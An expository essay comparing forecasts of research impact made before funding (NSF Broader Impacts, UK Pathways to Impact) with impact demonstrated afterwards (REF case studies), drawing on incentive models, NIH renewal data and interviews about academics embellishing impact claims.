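# Predicting research impact before funding and demonstrating it afterwards: which yields more honest information

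## What the NSF, the UK research councils and the REF ask researchers to say

Research impact assessment is the practice of judging research by its effects outside academia, such as a treatment that hospitals adopt or a factory process that burns less fuel. (Effects on other researchers are called academic impact.) Governments that fund research use it to account for the money and to push researchers towards work that benefits society. A funder can assess impact before the research takes place (ex ante), using the applicant's forecast or plan, or afterwards (ex post), using evidence of what followed.

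The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most basic research outside medicine, assesses the impact of research before funding it. The UK research councils, which award grants for specific projects, did the same until 2020. The UK also has a large system for assessing impact afterwards, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which universities show every several years what good their past research has done. Under both designs, the side that stands to gain the money describes the impact, and it is an open question which design produces more honest information. Philanthropic funders of AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, face the same choice and are free to mix the two.

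### Broader Impacts at the NSF

Since 1997, NSF has judged proposals on two criteria: Intellectual Merit, the potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts, the potential to benefit society. Applicants must address Broader Impacts in the one-page project summary and under its own heading in the project description, which may run to 15 pages. NSF sets no length for that section. The benefit may come from the research itself, from activities directly tied to the project, or from activities that the grant supports alongside it. A chemist can write that her catalyst might cut the energy use of fertiliser plants, or she can write only about a summer school she will run for science teachers.

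Outside reviewers ask the same questions about both criteria, including whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success. They then give the proposal one overall grade, from excellent to poor, without grading its societal claims separately. ASTC, the association of science centres and museums, wants NSF to score the two criteria separately because it says neither the agency nor the scientific community treats broader impacts consistently. According to Monmouth University, NSF cut the minimum number of external reviewers to two in late 2025. The university also warns applicants that weak broader impacts can get a proposal returned without review.

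After the award, the researcher files annual reports and a final report, and writes a short public account of the project's outcomes within 120 days of the grant's end. These reports cover impact, but NSF does not grade them against the original proposal, and they are written too early to cover most effects on the outside world. The one small ex post element is that applicants who have held an NSF grant in the past five years must describe its results in the new proposal, under both criteria, so reviewers see at least the applicant's own account of what the earlier grant achieved.

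NSF's rules for applicants are changing. Through the summer of 2026 applicants worked under edition 24-1 of the Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide, with two supplements that took effect on 8 December 2025 and 22 January 2026, according to the University of Utah's *NSF Releases Supplement 1 (NSF 26-200) and Supplement 2 (NSF 26-202)*. NSF deferred a newer edition it was preparing because an executive order required the government-wide grant rules to be rewritten first, Health Research (2026) reported. On 24 June 2026, the University of Michigan told its researchers, NSF announced that it would revise the guide and rename it the Guidance on Financial Assistance. It took comments on the draft until 24 August. The proposed changes include two that Cobb (2026) lists in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*. Senior leadership would review funding recommendations, adding another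 reader of the applicant's claims before an award is made, and NSF could terminate awards when priorities change.

The Broader Impacts criterion looks secure, though its name may change. In December 2025 a commission of the National Science Board, NSF's policy-making body, published the first review of the criteria since 2011 (Seger, 2026). According to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, the commission advised keeping both criteria and renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits". In slides on the report, the National Science Board (2026) called the two criteria appropriate and listed how proposals are evaluated among the things to improve.

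### Pathways to Impact and the Impact Summary

The UK research councils introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009. By the time the requirement ended, applicants had to write two documents. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, the Impact Summary, at most 4,000 characters long, described who outside academia would benefit from the research and how. The Pathways to Impact attachment, two pages long, set out how the applicant planned to engage with research users outside academia and bring about change there. Applicants submitted both with the grant application, before the research had produced any results.

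UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings the research councils together, ended both requirements for applications from 1 March 2020, having announced the change that January. One of the councils, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, wrote in its notice *Pathways to Impact* that the "impact agenda remains vital". UKRI held that impact had become a core part of the application process and no longer needed its own attachment. It was less clear what would replace the attachment. The University of Manchester told its staff to expect impact to remain a feature of applications and to wait for the guidance on individual funding calls. Two years later, Research Professional News reported that UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in grant proposals and planned a new reference guide.

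### The REF impact case study

Williams and Grant's *A Comparative Review of How the Policy and Procedures to Assess Research* traces Britain's ex post design to Australia's Research Quality Framework, which officials developed between 2004 and 2007. In 2006 a working group there concluded that impact metrics were too underdeveloped to use in allocating money. It proposed written statements of up to ten pages instead, with up to four case studies and the details of users whom assessors could contact. A new government cancelled the scheme in December 2007, and the minister responsible complained that its impact measure was "unverifiable and ill-defined". Meanwhile British officials were planning a cheaper successor to their own research assessment and hoped to run it mostly on metrics. Many of the academics and institutions they consulted objected, partly because citation counts would miss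 the value of research to its users. The officials then wrote impact into the design of the REF, adopting the Australian case study and inheriting the doubt about whether impact claims could be verified.

The REF guides the allocation of block funding, which universities receive as institutions rather than for named projects. REF 2029 (2025), the guidance overview for the current exercise, puts this funding at around £2 billion a year. Impact case studies carry 25 per cent of the score, up from 20 per cent for impact in the first REF in 2014. Research outputs carry 55 per cent, and strategy, people and research environment carry 20 per cent. If funding follows these weights, case studies now influence the allocation of roughly £500 million a year. Social Science Space's *At a Glance* (2019) made the same calculation for the 2021 exercise, with a quarter of £2 billion to be allocated for impact.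 Universities must submit by noon on 24 November 2028, and panels will assess the submissions during 2029, with results published that December.

The guidance module on engagement and impact, REF 2029 (2025), sets out what a university has to write. The REF team published it in December 2025, noting that small revisions might follow, and REF 2029 (2026) announced the final guidance on 11 November 2026. A case study has three narrative sections totalling at most 2,200 words, with a suggested 100 words to summarise the impact, 600 on the research behind it and 1,500 on the details of the impact. It also lists up to six references to the research and up to ten sources outside the university that could corroborate the claims.

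The impact described in a REF case study must have occurred between 1 August 2020 and 31 July 2028. The research may date from any time since the start of 2008, so a university can claim a benefit that came two decades after the finding. Panels disregard any impact that a university only expects in future. A case study can describe an effect at an early stage, but some change must already have happened, and preventing a harm counts as a change.

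Expert panels grade each case by the reach and significance of the impact. In REF 2014, four stars meant "outstanding" impacts, three stars "very considerable" ones and two stars "considerable" ones, and panels made one overall judgment of reach and significance. For REF 2029, all four main panels have agreed on shared criteria and quality definitions for the first time.

Panel members judge the submitted text and may not follow links for further evidence. The corroborating sources are used only in audits, which a panel can request and the REF team also carries out on a proportion of cases. It is uncertain how much an audit can catch. Simon Green of the University of Salford, who sat on a pilot panel, said in Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* that misrepresentation would be hard to prove unless the auditors found a very technical breach.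 He was talking about the statements on research environment. A case study gives auditors more to check, since its author has to name outside sources and state which claim each one supports. Still, both are written by an interested party, and most panel members will never see the evidence behind them.

The hardest thing to establish in a case study is attribution, which means showing that the research caused the effect. The REF team's test is that the impact "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced" without the research. If a panel decides that the research made no distinct and material contribution, it grades the case unclassified. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. A ministry can confirm in a letter that its officials had read the paper and changed a policy, but it cannot establish what they would have done had they not read it.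 So even a claim made after the fact involves some conjecture about the past. The test is also looser than it sounds, because several universities may claim the same impact in full, provided that each made a distinct and material contribution. Adding up the benefits in all the case studies would therefore count some of them more than once.

| | NSF Broader Impacts | UK Impact Summary and Pathways to Impact (2009 to 2020) | REF impact case study (2029 rules) |
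|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The applicant | The applicant | The university, on behalf of a subject unit |
| When | Before the research, in the grant proposal | Before the research, in the grant application | After the impact has begun; deadline November 2028 |
| About what unit of work | One proposed project | One proposed project | One impact and the body of research behind it, often several projects |
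| What money depends on it | That project's grant | That project's grant | A share of about £2 billion a year in block funding, with 25 per cent of the score resting on impact |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers and NSF staff before the award; NSF staff receive reports later | Peer reviewers and council panels before the award | An expert panel reads every case; auditors examine the evidence for some |

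### A forecast or a plan?

When the UK government announced the end of Pathways to Impact, it said the policy required applicants to "precisely forecast the long-term benefits" of projects with unpredictable results. Nobody can do that, so abolition was an easy decision if the description was accurate. A columnist in Research Professional News did not recognise the description, and added that it is never a good sign when the announcement of a new policy misrepresents the old one. Such critics thought applicants had been asked to attach a plan of activities, which any competent applicant can supply.

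An invented example shows the difference between a forecast and a plan. Suppose a team of chemists applies for £400,000 to develop a cheap sensor for lead in tap water. A forecast would be "Within five years of the end of the grant, at least one water company will be using the sensor to find lead pipes." This depends on what other people do, so it can turn out false however hard the chemists work. A plan would be "We will hold two workshops for water company engineers and lend them prototypes." The chemists could do all of this without any company adopting the sensor. Even if they dropped the workshops, a company might still adopt it after hearing about it in a conference talk.

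The critics have the stronger argument about the two-page attachment, which asked how applicants would engage with users. The government's phrase fits the Impact Summary better, where applicants had to say who would benefit and how. But "precisely" is still wrong, because an applicant could name a group of beneficiaries and a kind of benefit without giving a date, a quantity or a probability. The two documents were also not entirely distinct. A plan to bring about change outside the university depends on some belief that its steps will produce that change, and a reviewer who calls the plan good endorses that belief.

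The NSF section also covers both predicted effects and planned activities, and does so more openly. One applicant can describe the consequences of the findings, another a summer school for teachers, and both satisfy the criterion. This makes it harder to check later whether NSF applicants told the truth. Holding the summer school is within the applicant's power, so a high rate of kept promises there would be no evidence that researchers can foresee what their findings will do.

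### Candour, accuracy and usefulness

"Honest information" can mean at least three things, and the chemists' claim about water companies can pass or fail on each separately.

A claim is candid if the writer believes it. Suppose the lead chemist privately puts the sensor's chance of adoption at one in twenty, but she writes that water companies will use it, since she thinks reviewers expect her to say so. She has not been candid, even if the companies do end up using it.

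A claim is accurate if it is true or comes true, whether or not the researcher believes it. If a company adopts the sensor after all, the uncandid forecast was accurate. Her rival may believe every word of his own application and be wrong. Accuracy also depends on how easily a claim could turn out to be false. "This sensor could benefit water companies" is almost impossible to falsify, so it deserves little credit for being accurate.

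A claim of public benefit is useful if it helps an assessor tell better work from worse, which it does only if applicants with weaker projects are less likely to make it. Suppose 10 of 100 applications would lead to a real public benefit. If all 100 applicants promise one, a reviewer who reads the promise still has a one in ten chance of looking at a good application. If instead the same promise appears in 8 of the 10 good applications and only 18 of the other 90, then 8 of the 26 applications that contain it are good, and the reviewer's estimate rises from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

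The same tests apply after the event. Suppose the sensor succeeds, and in 2028 the university submits a case study reporting that three water companies used it and replaced 4,000 lead pipes. The university's staff may sincerely believe this. For the claim to be accurate, the companies must have replaced the pipes and the sensor must have made a difference. If a new regulation had already obliged them to replace those pipes by the same date, the case study would count the pipes correctly but wrongly credit the sensor. The case study is useful if it helps the panel rank it against others, but well-written cases of very unequal merit may look much alike.

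### Best cases against all applications

Claims in REF case studies would hold up far more often than claims in NSF proposals, but because of selection rather than honesty. Every applicant to NSF has to write about broader impacts, including those whose projects will come to nothing. A university chooses its case studies, and the REF team tells it to select the strongest examples and does not expect them to represent the unit's research as a whole. Social Science Space's description of the exercise as "a research-specific beauty contest" is fair.

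A unit with between 20 and 39.99 full-time staff submits only three cases, and one with between 120 and 169.99 submits seven. Suppose that a unit of 30 people has completed 120 projects since 2008, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of a real effect outside academia. On average, six projects will have had one, and the probability that at least three did is about 94 per cent, so the unit can very probably fill its quota with true stories. If all 120 applications had forecast a benefit, about 114 of the forecasts would have failed. The researchers would look reliable in their case studies and hopeless in their applications, even if they were equally honest in both. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because the case studies report only the successes. A university may also resubmit a case from 2014 or 2021 if the impact has continued into the new period.

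The ex ante record is also incomplete. Funders reject many applications, and most of those projects never happen as proposed, so nobody can find out whether their forecasts would have come true. Better evidence would come from a group of funded projects whose original forecasts survive, and where somebody has looked for the outcome of every project, including the dull ones.

The REF provides some of the information needed to link impact claims to the original grant applications. The published entry for *New Technologies and Changing Lives*, a REF 2021 case study about a history project, lists two grants that funded the research, worth £83,825 and £36,384, with their reference numbers. For REF 2029, where outside funders paid for the research, universities must supply the funder's name, the grant number and the amount. An investigator can in principle use the grant number to find the application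 and compare what the researcher expected with what the university later claimed. However, this is possible only for projects that universities chose to submit as case studies.

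## What incentive theory predicts about forecasts and retrospective claims

### When a claim costs nothing

Suppose a funder reads each applicant's statement about impact and never checks it afterwards. Half the applicants have a 20 per cent chance of producing a real public benefit, and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. Applicants know which half they are in, but the funder does not. All the applicants want the grant and think writing "impact is likely" will help, so they all write it. Before reading the statements, the funder should put each applicant's chance of impact at the average, 11 per cent. The funder has no reason to change that estimate after reading them, because every applicant makes the same claim, which economists call cheap talk.

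In this model, the funder's estimate is right on average, but it can't tell stronger applicants from weaker ones. If it has money for half of the applicants and picks at random, about 11 of every 100 grants will lead to a benefit, compared with 20 if it could pick out the stronger half. If reviewers instead take statements at face value, an applicant who candidly writes "there is a one in five chance" will lose to rivals who wrote "likely", and she will probably write "likely" herself next time.

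An applicant's statement becomes informative if somebody verifies it, if she has a reputation to lose, or if lying would leave her worse off. Each of these works only when it hurts weaker applicants more than stronger ones.

Punishing failed forecasts does little to separate strong applicants from weak ones, because most projects in both groups will fail. If a grant is worth £400,000 to an applicant, and 20 per cent of strong applicants and 2 per cent of weak ones achieve the impact they promised, a fine for failure must exceed about £408,000 to deter the weak applicants and stay below £500,000 to keep the strong ones. No funder fines researchers on that scale. A prize for success works much better. If the funder offers £100,000 for a demonstrated benefit, the prize is worth £20,000 on average to a strong applicant and £2,000 to a weak one. If the project would take £10,000 worth of either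 applicant's time, only the strong one has a reason to go ahead. The best theoretical argument for ex post assessment is that when success is rare, it is much stronger evidence than failure.

Reputation has the same problem as fines. If the funder starts with a 50 per cent probability that an applicant belongs to the stronger group, one failed forecast lowers it only to 45 per cent, while one success raises it to 91 per cent. About a third of the strong applicants would still have had no success after five projects, and some of them would be close to retirement by then.

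Several things can discourage applicants from lying. Some applicants dislike exaggerating, and the weak ones would have to exaggerate more. Writing an impact plan does not in itself discourage lying, because it takes weak and strong applicants the same effort. A letter committing a water company's own engineers to test the chemists' lead sensor would help, since the company is less likely to sign if those engineers doubt the sensor. A funder can also ask for a probability and grade it with a scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

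Forecasts made to NSF go almost unchecked, because it does not grade final reports against the original proposal. Under the REF, a university would take a real risk by inventing the water companies, because it has to name outside sources. But it risks little more by claiming that its research caused the impact than it would by making a forecast, since every university gains from such a claim and no audit can settle whether it is true.

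### Whose probabilities count

Reviewing research before or after the event would favour different projects even if every applicant were candid. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, built a mathematical model to show why. It concerns scientific value rather than benefits to society. They assume that scientists value a study for changing beliefs, either their own or those of their colleagues, and they compute its value before anyone knows the result:

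value of a study = the sum, over all possible results, of (probability of the result) × (value of the shift in belief that the result would cause)

They use scoring rules to measure shifts in belief. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The value of a result to a reader is how much she thinks it has improved her score. Under the Brier score, this equals the square of the change in her probability, so moving from 20 to 70 per cent gains her 0.25, while moving from 70 to 75 per cent gains her only 0.0025.

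The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use or whose beliefs are supposed to shift. Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the possible answers with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70 per cent of scientists in the field are almost certain that there is none, and 30 per cent are almost certain that there is. Anyone who has to change their mind values the result at 1, and everyone else values it at 0. The table follows Gross's grid for the same model in *Peer review, risky research, and the incentives scientists face* (2023).

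| What the researcher wants | Whose probabilities count | Whose beliefs should shift | Value of the Mars experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy her own curiosity | Hers | Hers | 0 |
| To publish the result (ex post review) | Hers | Her peers' | 0.3 if she thinks Mars is lifeless, 0.7 if she thinks it has life |
| A grant, from reviewers who care about their own learning (ex ante review) | The reviewers' | The reviewers' own | 0 |
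| A grant, from reviewers who care about the field's learning (ex ante review) | The reviewers' | Their peers' | 0.42 on average |

A researcher who is sure that Mars is lifeless expects the experiment to convert the 30 per cent who disagree, so she values it at 0.3. Reviewers who consider only their own learning give it no value, because each is already sure of the answer. If they consider what the field would learn, 70 per cent of them value the experiment at 0.3 and 30 per cent at 0.7, for an average of 0.42. Only ex post review lets a researcher benefit from her belief that her peers are wrong.

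The same paper considers a researcher who disagrees with an otherwise unanimous field. If she wants to publish, she does best with a question on which she is certain and her peers lean heavily the other way but are not wholly sure, because peers who were sure would dismiss her result as a fluke. If she wants a grant, she does best with a question the panel thinks could go either way, and her own opinion does not matter. Gross and Bergstrom also simulated 50 researchers who each chose the most promising of 15 questions, in a field divided into a majority and a minority camp. Those who sought publication mostly picked claims they believed and the field doubted, while those who sought grants picked questions on which the field as a whole was evenly balanced.

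Reviewers' judgments also depend on whose learning they are told to consider. The paper proves that, for experiments that settle a question conclusively, disagreement in the field lowers a proposal's value if reviewers consider what they themselves would learn and raises it if they consider what everyone would learn. In its authors' experience, funders often do not tell reviewers which to consider.

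### A surprise worth 10

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two kinds of review can differ. A researcher can do a safe study worth 3, or a risky one worth 10 if the result is surprising and 1 if it is expected. The community puts the chance of a surprise at 10 per cent. The researcher puts it at 50 per cent because she has seen something odd in her pilot data.

A grant panel uses the community's odds of a surprising result, 10%, so it values the risky study at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and funds the safe one. The researcher puts the odds at 50%, so she values the risky study at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. She will choose it if she can do the work without the panel's permission. If she gets the surprising result, referees will value it at the full 10, whether or not they agree that it was ever likely.

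She could tell the panel that she puts the odds at 50 per cent, but anyone who wanted money for a risky study would say the same, so the panel has good reason to keep its own estimate of 10 per cent. Her choice of project is more credible. A researcher who privately agreed with the community would expect only 1.9 from the risky study and would choose the safe one, which yields 3. Starting the risky study is therefore evidence that she rates its odds higher than the community does. Ex post review thus reveals private knowledge that applicants cannot credibly convey in a proposal.

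The researcher may instead be overconfident, and the community's 10 per cent estimate correct. Under ex post review she would still pick the risky study, which is worth 1.9 on average, 1.1 less than the safe one. The panel would rightly have stopped her. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give researchers' optimism as a reason a funder might justifiably limit risky projects.

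Even if she overestimates the chance of a surprise, the risky study is the better choice as long as the true chance exceeds two in nine, or about 22 per cent. A researcher who says 50 per cent when the truth is 30 is overconfident but still chooses well. For a funder, letting all such dissenters follow their own judgement beats the safe study if more than about 31 per cent of them really do face a 50 per cent chance and the rest face 10 per cent. Gross and Bergstrom do not estimate any such share. In their model, researchers make a single choice based on their own beliefs, so the analysis does not require deciding whose beliefs are correct.

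Ex post rewards eventually punish overconfidence, because a researcher who keeps backing bad ideas will have little to publish. In the short run, they also reward luck. If 100 overconfident researchers each have a true 10 per cent chance of getting a surprising result, about ten will get one. Anyone who reads only those ten papers will see only researchers who backed an unlikely idea and were right.

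### From scientific value to public benefit

The argument about probabilities also applies to societal impact. If the panel gives the lead sensor a 10 per cent chance of adoption and the chemist gives it 50, she will be keener to work on it under a system that pays for adopted sensors than under one where the panel judges proposals first. In an appendix, Gross and Bergstrom extend their mathematics to any decision that accurate beliefs would improve, including decisions about technology and policy. So the model covers how a study helps a water company choose between two pipe treatments by showing which one works, but not whether the company reads the study.

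The part about surprise does not apply to public benefit. A scientific result earns its 10 because people did not expect it, but replacing a lead pipe helps the household just as much if everyone foresaw it. Paying for public benefit therefore gives researchers no special reason to look for questions on which their peers are mistaken. It does let them use private knowledge, though they may not have much. The chemist probably knows more than the panel about her sensor, but a panel member who has worked for a water company may know more about what such companies buy.

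Public benefits are also harder to review after the event. In the model, ex post reviewers can judge the value of a result directly, but REF panels have only the university's account of it. The money then goes to the university, sometimes two decades after the research, and by then the person who chose the project may have moved or retired. These differences weaken the link between her private belief in 2026 and any reward for being right.

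Differences in importance between research questions complicate the comparison further. Gross and Bergstrom say their analysis holds best for questions that are roughly equal in other respects. They give the example of a possible antiviral drug for COVID-19, which may be well worth testing even if everyone agrees it will probably fail. Panels that assess societal impact routinely face such differences. An ex ante panel could rationally fund a 2 per cent chance of a very large benefit, but it could estimate the size of that benefit only from the applicant's claims and its own judgement. A reward that never falls below zero would also give researchers no reason to care whether a failed project was harmless or did damage.

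### A failed project looks like an idle one

Rewarding researchers for results has a drawback that the first model leaves out. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, treat the scientific community as an employer that rewards its members with money, jobs and prestige. The community can see what researchers publish, but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. When a project produces nothing, it can't tell whether the researcher attempted something difficult or did very little. Economists call this a hidden-action problem, and they use the same mathematics to study insurance and managers' pay.

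In the paper's main numerical example, each researcher chooses a level of effort and a level of risk, both between 0 and 1. Her chance of a publishable result is effort × (1 − risk), and the average value of a publishable result equals her level of risk. Average output is therefore effort × risk × (1 − risk). It peaks at 0.25 when everyone works at full effort and takes a risk of one half, so that half of all projects fail.

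If the community could see effort, it could pay a flat 0.25 to everyone who worked, whatever the result. Researchers would then have no reason to avoid risk, even if the community could not observe how much risk they took. But because it cannot see effort, it has to pay more for publications than for failures, or nobody would work. Researchers who put in the work on a risky project that fails are therefore paid less too. Very large rewards for major discoveries would make researchers willing to take risks again, and a planner who cared most about output would offer them and get the full output of 0.25. Researchers would be worse off, because they dislike uncertain incomes. Under the reward scheme they would prefer, output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower.

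The model represents this dislike by having satisfaction grow with the square root of income. A researcher who receives 0.5 half of the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.25 on average, but she would be just as happy with a guaranteed 0.125. Anyone who asks her to bear the risk of failure must pay her for it or accept that she will choose safer projects.

Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case in which effort affects the chance of publication and nothing else. A second numerical example, in which effort also improves the published work, gives a similar result, but they do not prove the general case. They also assume that all researchers are alike and that each attempts a single project. A real laboratory can run one risky study alongside two safe ones, which reduces the problem.

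The problem is probably worse for societal impact, because failure is even weaker evidence of a lack of effort. The chemists may work hard and well, and the water companies may still buy a cheaper sensor from somebody else. However, a funder of particular projects can observe more than a scattered scientific community can. Its staff can visit the laboratory, read progress reports and ask for the data from failed experiments. To the extent that they can recognise honest effort, the funder can safely forgive failure.

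NSF collects annual reports that could serve this purpose, but it also asks applicants for the results of their earlier grants. Gross and Bergstrom point out that when funders make new grants depend on past output, they discourage the risky work they say they want. The two still think this may be a reasonable compromise for funders who can verify only outputs.

### Risk and renewal at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for such a penalty in data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Its standard grant, the R01, supports a scientist who runs a laboratory, and when the money runs out she can compete for another cycle on the same project. They followed 103,164 grant cycles held by 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015, of which 45.2 per cent led to a renewal. They had no direct record of how risky each project was, so they built four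 measures of risk from the papers each grant produced. They compared renewal rates between the riskiest and the safest tenth on each measure.

| Measure of risk | What it captures | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The gap between the grant's most cited and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work while ignoring the studies it built on | 11.1 points lower |
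| Pivoting | The share of topic combinations that were new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | The share of topic combinations that no comparable grantee was proposing to study | 4.0 points lower |

These gaps remain after adjusting for the investigator's age, sex, degree, citations and earlier funding, the institution's funding, the year and the review panel, among other things. They are large relative to the average renewal rate of 45 per cent. One exception is that grants with the most disruptive papers did better than those just below them. Grants with more novel work, measured by topic combinations that had only recently entered the literature, were renewed more often, so panels apparently liked new ideas but disliked risk.

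Azoulay and Greenblatt call their findings robust correlations and do not claim causation. The data do not distinguish investigators whom the panel turned down for renewal from any who did not apply. The risk measures are based on outcomes, so a grant may look risky because the project went badly for reasons that had little to do with its original ambition. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice the investigator makes in advance, which is closer to the theory. The study leaves out grants without publications and investigators who had never won a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that both omissions make the penalty look smaller than it is.

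Renewal panels review both the results of the first grant and a plan for the next one, so the penalty for risky work could come from either of Gross and Bergstrom's models. Panels may doubt that risky ideas will work, or they may take weak results as a sign of idleness. If weak results were the whole explanation, the penalty should disappear among grants with similar numbers of papers in similar journals. It shrank in some cases but did not disappear, which suggests that reviewers also penalized the risky work itself. However, risk affects how much a project publishes, and Azoulay and Greenblatt warn that controlling for output can introduce bias.

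Azoulay and Greenblatt split the grants by how far the abstract of the funded proposal had already moved away from the investigator's earlier work. The penalty for changing topic was about the same in both halves, so even scientists who had proposed a new direction, won a panel's approval for it and carried it out were less likely to win renewal. A researcher who notices this has a reason to propose something safer next time, even if the funder says it wants bold ideas.

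The authors suspect that the penalty is larger than society should want. On most of the measures, it was larger for new investigators and for more novel research, although reviewers know least about the potential of these projects and so have the most to learn from them. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones later received more citations from patents, the study's closest measure of impact outside academia. For the measure of extreme outcomes, this relation reversed after adjustment for productivity in the first grant cycle. The patent evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the average result for risky grants that panels renewed does not show how those that narrowly missed renewal would have done.

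Two smaller studies look at how reviewers handle risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found that judgements of risk dominate reviewers' evaluations of proposals and explain some of the disagreement between reviewers, but a reviewer's own tolerance for risk did not predict the scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects, and the researchers favoured those on which reviewers disagreed. Funding agencies usually average the scores, so a project with one enthusiast and several sceptics loses to one that everybody quite likes. The caution may therefore come partly from averaging. There is little experimental evidence on what would work better. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found that randomised studies of evaluation especially neglect how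 opinions are combined.

### A funder that tolerates early failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, backs people rather than projects, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. NIH grantees face shorter review cycles and can be denied renewal if a project fails. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Howard Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, weighting the comparison group to resemble the investigators and tracking how each group's output changed over time. The Howard Hughes investigators produced more hits and more flops.

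The extra flops make the result more persuasive. If the institute had simply picked better scientists, one would expect more hits and fewer flops, whereas researchers who had started to take more risks would produce more of both. But Howard Hughes investigators differ from NIH grantees in several ways, including how much freedom they have and how long they can wait for results, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from tolerance of failure. It also doesn't show that NIH panels penalise risk, as Azoulay and Greenblatt note, because one system can encourage risk without the other penalising it. The study counted hits and flops among scientific papers, so it doesn't show whether the same freedom would lead to more treatments in hospitals.

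The institute picks people based on evidence of past success, then pays for their work before knowing the results. It therefore does not need to believe an unchecked forecast about any particular project. This method is poor at finding newcomers with good ideas and no record.

### Who bears the risk of failure

Under an ordinary grant the funder bears the risk, since it pays whether or not the work succeeds. A funder can usually bear this risk because it spreads it over many projects. With 100 independent projects, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, it will almost always see between 10 and 30 successes, while a researcher with one such project has an 80 per cent chance of failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt make the same point about portfolios, but add that public officials who answer to politicians may still prefer a steady run of modest results.

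A prize moves the risk to the researcher. The £100,000 prize in the earlier example was worth £20,000 on average to a strong applicant, and the project would cost her £10,000 of her own time. But if she has no other income and values money by its square root, as in the hidden-action model, a one in five chance of £100,000 is worth no more to her than a certain £4,000, so she will not do the project. The funder would have to raise the prize to £250,000 to persuade her. This would still keep out the weak applicants, but the funder would spend £50,000 on average for work that costs £10,000. A researcher with a secure salary would accept a much smaller prize, which is one reason why prizes suit tenured professors better than people on short contracts.

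Under the REF, the university takes on risk that would otherwise fall on the researcher. It pays salaries while the research is under way and collects the money years later for whichever projects succeeded. With dozens of researchers, it can average out much of the luck. But the more it protects them from that risk, the less any of them gains from being right about which projects will work.

An outside investor could take the university's place by paying for the work now in return for a share of a later award. The researcher would then have her salary, and the funder would still pay only for success. But the investor would have to choose projects before the results came in, which requires the same kind of forecast a grant panel makes. Unlike the panel, the investor would lose money by believing every applicant who says success is likely.

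## Whether researchers mean what they write: interviews and text analysis

Theory predicts that if nobody checks their forecasts, applicants will promise impact whether or not they expect any. Academics in the UK and Australia have told an interviewer that they do roughly this. There is less evidence on people who write REF case studies, and most of it concerns their wording rather than their beliefs.

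Writers can mislead by inventing, exaggerating or leaving things out. Suppose two water companies tried the chemists' lead sensor for a month and sent it back. The university would be inventing if it wrote that a third company had bought the sensor, and exaggerating if it wrote that the trials had "transformed" the search for lead pipes. If it described the trials without mentioning that both companies returned the sensor, every sentence would be true but the reader would still get the wrong idea. An auditor who checks each sentence against its source can catch the invented sale but will miss the omission.

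### What applicants admitted

Between 2012 and 2014 Jennifer Chubb, a doctoral student at the University of York, interviewed 50 academics at two research-intensive universities, one in the UK and one in Australia. They held mid-career or senior posts in fields from the arts to engineering and had written grant applications. Some had also reviewed impact statements. The interviews were part of the research for her thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (2017). In slides for CGHE, a research centre on higher education, she listed questions including how researchers saw their responsibilities and what problems the new impact policies raised for academic freedom and the value of knowledge.

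*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) reports what academics said about Pathways to Impact and its Australian counterpart. One UK professor said of an embellished claim, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." In a blog post about the article, the academic Mathews quotes another UK professor, who distinguished the research in the middle of a proposal from the "untruths" at its edges about what the research might do.

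A few interviewees described their own conduct, but many of the most quoted remarks are about academics in general. An Australian professor claimed that anyone who had never embellished an application would be in trouble with their head of department. Another said it was virtually impossible to win an Australian grant without lying. These remarks are good evidence of what the professors thought was normal but weaker evidence of what their colleagues did, since professors rarely know whether their colleagues believe their own impact statements.

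Most of what the interviewees described was exaggeration. Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer (2021) returned to the same interviews in *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* and found that applicants had reasons to inflate an effect's scale, significance and certainty. Certainty is especially easy to inflate in a forecast, because the applicant only has to write "will".

Some went further and invented a practical use for research that had none in view. Chubb and Watermeyer's own article in The Conversation, *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, gives the example of researchers on basic human functioning who might be tempted to promise a happier public. The pressure was greatest in fields such as theoretical physics, aesthetics and literary theory, where no practical benefit was obvious. An applicant can claim an expectation she does not have,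 even though she cannot fabricate a future event as one can fabricate a sale.

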